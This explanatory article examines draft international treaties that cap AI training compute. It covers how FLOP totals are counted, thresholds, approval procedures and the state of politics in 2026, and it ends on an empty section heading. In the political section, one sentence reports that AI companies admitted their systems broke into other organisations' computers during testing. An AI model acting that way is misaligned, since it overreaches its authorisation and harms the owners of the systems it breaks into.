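# Treaty limits on AI computing power for a central research body and for everyone else

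## Why treaties would limit computing power, and which drafts exist

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international treaties around such a cap. The drafts restrict *external actors*, a term that covers states, their armed forces, companies, universities and individuals. Some also create a *central body*, an international organisation that either may train larger systems than anyone else or only carries out inspections and administers the rules. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force.

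Most of the drafters want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before people know how to control it. They propose treaties because they doubt that one country's halt would last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up.

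### Chips, training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Software feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers do this on AI chips, which are specialised processors that carry out many multiplications at once. The Nvidia H100 is the usual standard of comparison. Post-training is a further round of training after the first large run. It turns a raw text predictor into, for example, an assistant that follows instructions or reasons through a problem. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference and does not change the weights.

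Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP is a total, like the kilometres a car has driven, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a speed. A *training cap* prohibits training runs that use more than a set total of FLOP. Several drafts add a lower *monitoring threshold*, above which a developer may train only after declaring the run and accepting oversight.

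The figure 10^24 FLOP recurs in the drafts. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a single chip would need about eighty years to finish a training run of that size. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Meta trained Llama 3 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, in a data centre drawing 27 megawatts. That cluster could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about two days. The same paper puts training runs on clusters of about 100,000 H100s at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a hundred to a thousand times the figure in the drafts.

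Smaller systems also exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues list the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Public data are thin, and only some models have confident estimates, but the cap would clearly be below the compute used to train models that people were already using in 2025, and well below that of frontier models.

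### The case for regulating compute

The worry is about what an AI model can do, but treaties would limit computing power partly for practical reasons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the treaty proposals, describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase from earlier work on computing power.

Computing power for frontier training is detectable because it requires thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Satellites, infrared imaging, power records and customs data can reveal such a site. An algorithm is harder to detect because it fits on a memory stick.

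Computing power is excludable, meaning that someone can withhold it, because very few companies are involved in making the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary*, a short guide to the draft by Scher and colleagues at the institute, points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments already exploit these bottlenecks. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes an American plan to require licences for chips going to foreign data centres that could rent capacity to Chinese companies. The plan would apply above a computing capacity equal to roughly 750 H100 chips. By late November 2026, the Commerce Department had introduced restrictions of this kind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge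 of military AI*.

Export controls, though, deny chips to a rival without limiting AI training at home. They may also gradually remove the supply bottleneck by pushing the rival to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". On that estimate, a treaty could rely on the concentrated supply chain for some years.

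Compute is quantifiable because a simple product approximates the total:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16,000 H100 chips would take about 72 days to perform the 4 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3. An inspector who knows the chips and the running time can therefore check a developer's declaration without understanding the model.

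The most important reason to limit computing power may be that a developer knows the approximate size of a training run before starting it, but can test capabilities only once there is something to test. Scher and colleagues base their argument on this difference. If a model that could do catastrophic harm already exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. They therefore want the limit to apply before anyone starts training a dangerous model.

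Capability tests are also not yet good enough to be the sole basis for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has conceded that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Among other possible measures, training data quality has no standard metric, model architecture is hard to quantify, and the number of parameters rises with training compute but is harder to monitor.

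The weak point of a compute cap is the assumption that more compute means more danger. This assumption rests on *scaling laws*, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers spend more compute on training them. These are regularities in past data, and critics doubt that they make compute a sound measure of risk. Better algorithms make compute a less reliable measure still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues admit that a compute cap would not restrict a new approach to AI that needed few chips.

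The case for limiting compute is strong on enforcement but much weaker on risk. Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect", a first filter for finding the models worth a closer look. That seems fair, since none of the alternatives can be both measured from outside and known in advance. But any fixed threshold starts to become outdated on the day the parties sign.

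### The drafts

A 2023 proposal would make the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and would place everyone else under a global moratorium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual work.) The proposal is more an institutional design than a legal text, and it doesn't address how to get states to agree.

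Tolga Bilge's Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), also from 2023, sets two compute limits. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may train AI above the lower limit, and no one may develop AI above the higher one.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a full treaty of fourteen articles, borrowing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC. Their draft bans systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulates those above a lower "Danger Threshold". It also commits the parties to negotiate the creation of an agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust both thresholds and research how to control powerful AI.

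*A Narrow Path* (2024), a policy plan by Andrea Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, would also regulate training compute. They prefer compute to parameter counts because authorities can monitor it more easily.

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025). Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could have development paused if it judged the risk unacceptable. The proposal includes no exemption for an international laboratory.

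The MIRI draft (2025), by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed of the group. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs, move AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Its technical body would inspect and could test models, but would not build superintelligence. A closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a warning that its writers are not versed in international law.

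*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, has a different aim: to work out how several countries might build AGI together. An appendix gives a plain-English treaty for doing so. The author describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. An earlier Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), used as its model Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

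Drafters disagree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four deal mainly with verification and do not specify a limit, while the other four prohibit training above totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### A ban and a legal trigger

A law can use a compute threshold to impose duties on developers without prohibiting any training. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties, but developers may still train such models and larger ones. By MIRI's count, about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor has since revoked, set 10^26 FLOP as the point at which developers had to report to the government.

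*How to Catch a GPU* calls a threshold "strict" if it prohibits and "regulated" if it leads to licensing or monitoring. Miotti and Wasil use one of each. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is harder to classify. Crossing its threshold only triggers audits, but the audits can lead to a halt. The treaty forbids models that the institutes judge too dangerous, however far above the threshold they are. Citing the EU figure as a precedent for a cap therefore claims too much, because the figure shows that legislators will write a FLOP count into law but not whether they would forbid anyone to exceed it.

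### The political position in 2026

Governments discussed the risks of AI at length in the autumn of 2026, but none of the resulting texts sets a compute cap. In mid-September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hsiao (2026) recounts in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump then rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China, while President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unattainable.

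On 21 September more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* notes that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France did not sign. That deal is the White House accord of 29 September, which runs to under 400 words and was signed by Trump and the heads of six technology companies. It asks for internal controls and an outside auditor. No law backs it, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" that companies "should" act.

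The talks between Washington and Beijing are closer to the drafters' concerns. In late September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI ("super intelligence" in the American version) and a channel for reporting incidents, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. TechRadar adds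 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The drafts do include counterparts to the incident channel. Miotti and Wasil provide for a hotline between leaders, and MIRI's suggested path to its own agreement would set up secure channels between officials in the second stage, well before any negotiated limit on training. In the first stage, each country would track its own AI chips, a measure the two governments have not announced.

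Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI replies that such will often appears suddenly, perhaps after an alarming accident. Events by the autumn of 2026 gave little support to that hope. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, and the United States responded with the voluntary accord. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow such regulation. His objection applies to any treaty cap on computing power, however generous.

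## What a compute limit counts

Two governments could agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP and still disagree about whether a particular model exceeds it. That depends on which operations count, how far back the count goes, and whether the total is for one training run or for the finished model. The drafts differ on these points and leave some of them open.

### Estimating the total

The estimate based on chips, speed and time needs hardware records. Another estimate needs only two facts about the model:

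training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more operations each, which makes six. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

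6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is over six times a cap of 10^24 FLOP but below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A developer training on the same 15 trillion tokens could stay under the cap only with a model of about 11 billion parameters or fewer.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the AI Act, set out both methods. In one example, a developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed. Two other examples show that a compute cap does not directly limit a model's size. A model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, while a model six times as large took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion.

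The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so using their full parameter count would greatly overstate the total compute. Even where the formula fits, the result is approximate, and the European Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is reasonable for a reporting duty, but under a ban, a developer who declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^24, which is over the limit. The training article drafted by Scher and colleagues requires an estimate before each monitored run but sets no margin of error.

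### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise, but chips process them faster, and training still works with a good deal of rounding. Developers therefore use 16-bit or 8-bit formats for most of the arithmetic in large training runs.

Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this leaves out almost all the work in a modern training run, which mostly uses shorter operations. They can't have meant that, and a tribunal might convert shorter operations into 32-bit equivalents. If it converted them by length, a 16-bit operation would count as half a FLOP and an 8-bit operation as a quarter, so the cap would in effect double for 16-bit training and quadruple for 8-bit training.

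Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format used, whichever is higher. Their definition doesn't state how to convert between formats, but the same article measures chip capacity by multiplying speed by bit length, which suggests that conversion follows the number of bits. One 32-bit operation would then count as two, while one 8-bit operation would still count as one. A developer gains no allowance by switching to a shorter format. The European Commission uses a simpler rule, counting all operations equally whatever their precision.

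The word "floating-point" leaves a smaller gap, because some chips can do AI calculations with whole numbers (integers), and these don't count as floating-point operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) points out that President Biden's revoked executive order referred to "integer or floating-point operations". A treaty could easily copy that phrase.

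### Runs, systems and their ancestors

Scher and colleagues apply their cap to training runs, which they define broadly as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, self-play and large searches for the best training settings. Using one model to write training text for another seems to fall outside this definition, because it changes no parameters.

Miotti and Wasil apply their limit to the system. Parties to their treaty would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any system if the compute "required to develop" it exceeds the threshold. If one company used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to build a system that a more skilled team could have built with 8 × 10^23, it is unclear which figure would count as "required". Their definition of compute adds to the uncertainty because it covers "processing power and other electronic resources" used to train, validate,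 deploy and run models, which mixes the hardware with the work done on it.

The European Commission has had to be more specific, because the AI Act is in force and the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests don't count, nor do failed experiments that informed only the researchers. Developers may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers.

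Synthetic data that anyone can access is also exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. This is practical, but the same data can count toward one model's total and not another's, depending only on whether somebody has published it.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, proposes the widest count in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), the technical part of an essay on how to avoid building AGI. He works backwards from an AI model's output, counting every computation that could have changed it. If one of those computations used another model's output, he counts that model's training too. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input. For example, if a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the discarded models don't count, though they presumably would if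 software made the choice.

Aguirre's method gives the best account of where a model's abilities came from, but it would be very hard to audit. The internet now contains a great deal of text written by AI models. Taken literally, his rule would add the training compute of every model that wrote some of this text to the total for any model trained on it, except where someone could show that a person had edited the text. An inspector can verify the compute used in a single training run much more easily.

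### Merged, taught and retrained models

Three kinds of model show how these definitions differ. The table assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP and ignores number formats. The merged model combines three models that each took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The taught model took only 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train but learned from the answers of a teacher model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The retrained model is an older model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has since had two more rounds of training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each.

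| Definition | Merged model | Taught model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 8 × 10^23 for each run | 2 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 for each new run, under a separate limit |
| Miotti and Wasil | Unclear; 2.4 × 10^24 if all three count as development | Unclear; 2 × 10^23 or over 10^26 | About 3.2 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23, plus the making of any private teaching data | About 3.2 × 10^24 if the same developer retrains it |
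| Keep the Future Human | 2.4 × 10^24 | Just over 10^26 | About 3.2 × 10^24 |

Merging can be as simple as averaging the weights of several models, which takes almost no computation. Scher and colleagues define training as optimisation by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", which probably excludes averaging. The European Commission accounts for merging by adding up the training compute of all the merged models. But if three merged models share a common ancestor, a simple sum counts the ancestor's training compute three times, whereas Aguirre's tracing method would count each computation once. A merged model may also be less capable than a single model trained with the combined total.

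Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one, called the teacher. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that this separates a deployed model's abilities from the size of the original training run. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training and counts only the compute it uses to produce private data. A teacher with a trillion parameters, using two operations per parameter for each token, would spend 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens. That is a five-hundredth of the 10^26 in the example, so the count leaves out nearly all the compute behind the small model's abilities.

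Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total can instead prohibit too much. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would outlaw every model distilled from one above the cap, including a translation program small enough to run on a phone. This matters much less at the cap of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposes. A treaty with a low cap would need a separate rule for distillation.

Scher and colleagues made the most provision for retraining. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. The drafters accept that they can't stop people from using these models, but think they can prevent large modifications. They therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training and classify all further training of pre-agreement models as post-training.

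The limit applies to each run, though, and neither the definitions nor the training article adds successive runs together. Oversight covers part of this gap, because runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval in advance and inspectors could refuse a series that was plainly one project. Smaller runs need no approval, and nobody has to total them. The definition of post-training also covers new models, which it probably shouldn't, since the drafters' notes show that they were aiming at older ones. A new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10^23 of post-training would break the post-training limit while using half of the general allowance.

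The European Commission's guidance treats everything a company does to its own model as part of one lifecycle and counts it toward one total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second company adds 2.4 × 10^24, the total passes the Act's threshold of 10^25, but neither company acquires the extra duties under this test because the addition is only 30 per cent of the original. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. A hard cap would have no such fallback unless the drafters included one. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

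A compute total that stayed with the weights, no matter who trained them next, would handle retraining better. It would depend on good records, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that companies don't always disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use.

### Training, inference and hardware

A treaty clause can limit any of four quantities: the total FLOP used to train a model, the FLOP used in post-training alone, the speed at which a finished model runs (in FLOP/s), or the amount of hardware that someone may hold or connect without supervision (in H100-equivalents).

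A hardware limit restricts training indirectly, by making it slow. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A hardware limit also restricts inference, which a cap on training FLOP does not.

A limit that counts only initial training has become much weaker since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. In this form of post-training, a model attempts many problems, software or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Developers now commonly use it to produce models that reason at length before answering.

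The amounts of compute can be modest. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generated a trillion tokens of attempted solutions, that would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on all of them would take another 4.2 × 10^23. The total of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP is less than a tenth of the compute used in the initial training run. A clause that covered only initial training would count none of it, but the post-training limit in the MIRI draft would prohibit the run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes the extra training needed for this kind of reasoning as potentially very efficient in both data and compute, with significant gains in performance.

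Heavy inference is harder to deal with because it may involve no further training. A developer can let a model work for longer on each problem, or sample many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) presents this as a threat to training thresholds in general, since a model below the threshold might perform as well as one above it. As of March 2025, however, many techniques reached a plateau beyond which extra inference stopped helping. Even then, a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showed no plateau over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

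*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, published that July, reports that inference uses about four times as much compute as training and that a further shift towards inference is likely. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because much inference serves more customers without improving any individual answer. Still, a cap on training leaves most AI computation unrestricted. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the existing legal threshold regimes attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

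Most of the treaty drafts share this omission. Miotti and Wasil recognise that new prompting techniques will reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system, but their thresholds are still based on the compute used in development. They also ban the use of human-level AI and other highly dangerous systems, however much compute went into them, but set no numerical limit on inference. Scher and colleagues permit inference on existing models and rely on a low training cap and monitored chips.

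*How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, does limit inference. It proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation behind any output, including the inference that produced it, and a separate speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. An AI agent that ran at the maximum speed, with each step depending on its earlier work, would use up the entire 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, even before counting its training.

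The speed limit also needs a clearer unit. For a model running steadily, Aguirre approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster. A popular chatbot that answered millions of unrelated questions from one data centre could therefore reach the limit even if no single conversation used much compute. A limit on each connected task would fit his purpose better, but inspectors would have to know which computations belonged to the same task.

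*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses counting the total compute used in development and deployment, with cloud providers reporting large amounts of inference. It says this would be more intrusive, because the authorities would have to learn something about what customers were doing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and using a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This is easier to administer because both thresholds still refer to training, but the lower one would become the usual limit as more developers adopted such post-training.

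### Compute as a proxy for danger

Even a perfect count of compute would not measure danger. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate. The best-known case against the measure is the computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that such thresholds will probably fail to reduce the risk. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025), a think tank, has since criticised the AI Act's thresholds as "unidimensional" and a departure from the Act's original, technologically neutral design.

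A limit on operations can permit a distilled model that is capable despite its low total, and prohibit a large model that does only one harmless thing. The European Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which it does not regard as general-purpose AI. A weather model trained with slightly more would break a treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP unless the treaty exempted it.

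*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the standard reply that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for choosing which models deserved scrutiny, partly because regulators can quantify it early. The timing matters most for a treaty. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the initial training run, before there is a model to test. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they settled for compute because there is no model to test at that stage.

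This reply is convincing for a rule for choosing which models to examine. It gives less support to a ban, where a false alarm stops a project instead of causing an inspection. Pistillo and colleagues favour compute thresholds only as a trigger for further scrutiny. The AI Act takes a similar approach. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may present evidence that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the developer bears the burden of proof. The MIRI draft instead assumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence.

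Drafters who fear extinction can defend that choice, since they would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case. But a stricter presumption does nothing about a dangerous system below the cap, so Miotti and Wasil, like the MIRI drafters, also prohibit superintelligence directly, however much compute its developers use. Inspectors could enforce that prohibition only if they recognised a superintelligent system in time.

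## The limits proposed for states, companies and other external actors

The limits proposed for external actors range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month, so a single chip could reach the lowest limit in that time. Reaching the highest limit in a month would take about a million chips.

| Draft | Level in FLOP | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month | What applies above it |
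|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 1 | Developers and users must show that they follow national safety rules |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 1,000 | Ban on development, transfer, possession and use |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10 | Prior report, approval on site and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23, post-training only | 100 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 1,000 | Ban, apart from authorised exceptions |
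| TAISC | 10^23 | 100 | Only the Joint AI Safety Laboratory may train |
| TAISC | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 | Ban for everyone |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Left to the AI safety institutes | – | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Forethought | 10^27 | 1,000,000 | Approval and oversight by the central body |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27, including inference | 1,000,000 | Ban |

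The TAISC figures come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues, which also covers several looser proposals. Robert Trager and co-authors suggest regulating above 10^24 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI prefers 10^25 and would also consider a model's parameters and whether developers expect it to surpass GPT-4, though it concedes that this last test may be hard to enforce. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors use levels of risk instead of a number. They would reserve development above a "tolerable" level for an international laboratory and prohibit it above an "unacceptable" one.

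A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run at the approval level of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, and one at Forethought's level of 10^27 about $1 billion. The lower limits would therefore affect university departments and small companies, while only the richest developers would reach the highest.

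### Who has to obey

A treaty binds states, which then have to apply its limits to everyone else. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct training runs above the limits or let any entity in its jurisdiction do so. A company would answer to its own government under national law. The United States has carried out earlier treaties this way. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, it passed a law in 1998 to apply the convention to private firms, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

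Miotti and Wasil also put the duty on states, but they leave more to national discretion. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must make developers and users show that they have "appropriate" safeguards. The draft suggests information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits, but only as examples. One country could require all four while another required only a short form, and both could claim to comply. The low starting point makes this problem worse because it brings in models that are tiny by current standards. The European Commission's example of a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 130 times the lower limit, so anyone who used it would also need to show safeguards.

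The same draft covers "civilian or military" AI. Scher and colleagues don't use that phrase in their training article, but their ban applies to the party itself and contains no military exemption. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would "ideally" apply to military models as well, which is weaker wording than in the other two but may simply be realistic. Under the MIRI draft, an American military laboratory that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to admit a Chinese inspector and get the inspector's written consent. To protect classified training data, the draft requires supervised access, logs and safeguards against copying, and it bars inspectors from removing storage devices. Even so, neither country's armed forces would readily accept these terms. They would probably keep their runs below 10^22 FLOP, rely on existing models, or press for an exception.

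Forethought proposes incentives to extend its limit to countries that never join. A non-member stays "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked members. Countries in good standing receive a share of the project's profits, access to some of its models, and promises that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that loses this standing loses these benefits and all AI-related trade with members. This gives small countries a good reason to comply, but a country with its own chips and a large home market has less to lose.

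### Approval before training

The MIRI draft has the most demanding approval procedure. Suppose a French university wants to train a model of protein structure with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, at a cost of perhaps $50,000. Before training starts, France must report the run to the treaty's technical body and supply all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. The body's staff can refuse approval if they don't get enough access to the data. They also agree in advance which small changes the researchers may make during training.

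An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must then be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

The inspectors also check the code against a list of approved techniques, which Scher and colleagues call the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI says the list would probably allow methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. The list is meant to support the draft's ban on research into better training methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm in a declared run would suggest that someone had broken the ban. But it would also exclude harmless new methods, such as one for modelling proteins, until the technical body approved them.

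This procedure suits a run close to 10^24 FLOP, but for a run close to 10^22 FLOP it would require officials from two governments to attend a computation costing $10,000. MIRI chose the lower figure so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident, and estimates that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach it. That estimate assumes peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak speed the chips would take about 18 days, which is still a small run for a start-up that rents its chips. The number of runs needing approval could be very large, and the training article sets no deadline for a decision.

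The two vetoes are also open to abuse. The article doesn't require an inspector to give reasons, so either government could delay a commercial rival's project and claim to be acting out of caution. The United States and China could retaliate against each other, but France couldn't, because it has no inspector. Scher and colleagues accept this imbalance because they think the treaty can't work unless both powers trust it, and they expect each to trust only its own checks. Raising the approval level to 10^23 FLOP would exempt many small projects from approval without changing the ban at 10^24, but it would reduce the early warning that monitoring provides about better algorithms.

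Forethought's proposal would require approval far less often, but would concentrate the power to grant it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes in the central body, and permission for an outside training run is not on the list of major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could apparently grant or refuse it alone. The proposal is also inconsistent. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text lets them train above 10^27 FLOP if they have approval and accept checks that the model will not be able to "meaningfully automate" AI research.

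### Exceptions for medicine, cars and safety tests

A flat ban above 10^24 FLOP would also stop large models built for a single useful task. Scher and colleagues therefore let the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exception can either permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption that the technical body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

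These exceptions depend on a model's purpose, which is a poor guide to what else the model can do. A car company might train on so much video and text that its driving model could also write software or plan experiments. The clause sets no upper limit on compute for an authorised run and doesn't require the finished model to be narrow. A safer version would cap the compute for these runs, perhaps at ten times the general limit, and restrict the training data to the declared field. Inspectors could check the data restriction more easily than a claim about purpose, because they see the data anyway.

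The presumption of approval may also be weaker than it seems. It applies to the technical body, but a run in this range also needs written consent from the American and Chinese inspectors, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the presumption binds them. If it doesn't, a hospital could have the technical body's approval and still be unable to start its run.

Miotti and Wasil include no exceptions, so a cancer-screening model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be as illegal as a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute. Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP is high enough that it hardly needs exceptions, and its condition for approval is based on a dangerous ability rather than a field of use. That criterion is better in principle, but applying it requires capability tests, which are not yet reliable.

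### Models that already exist

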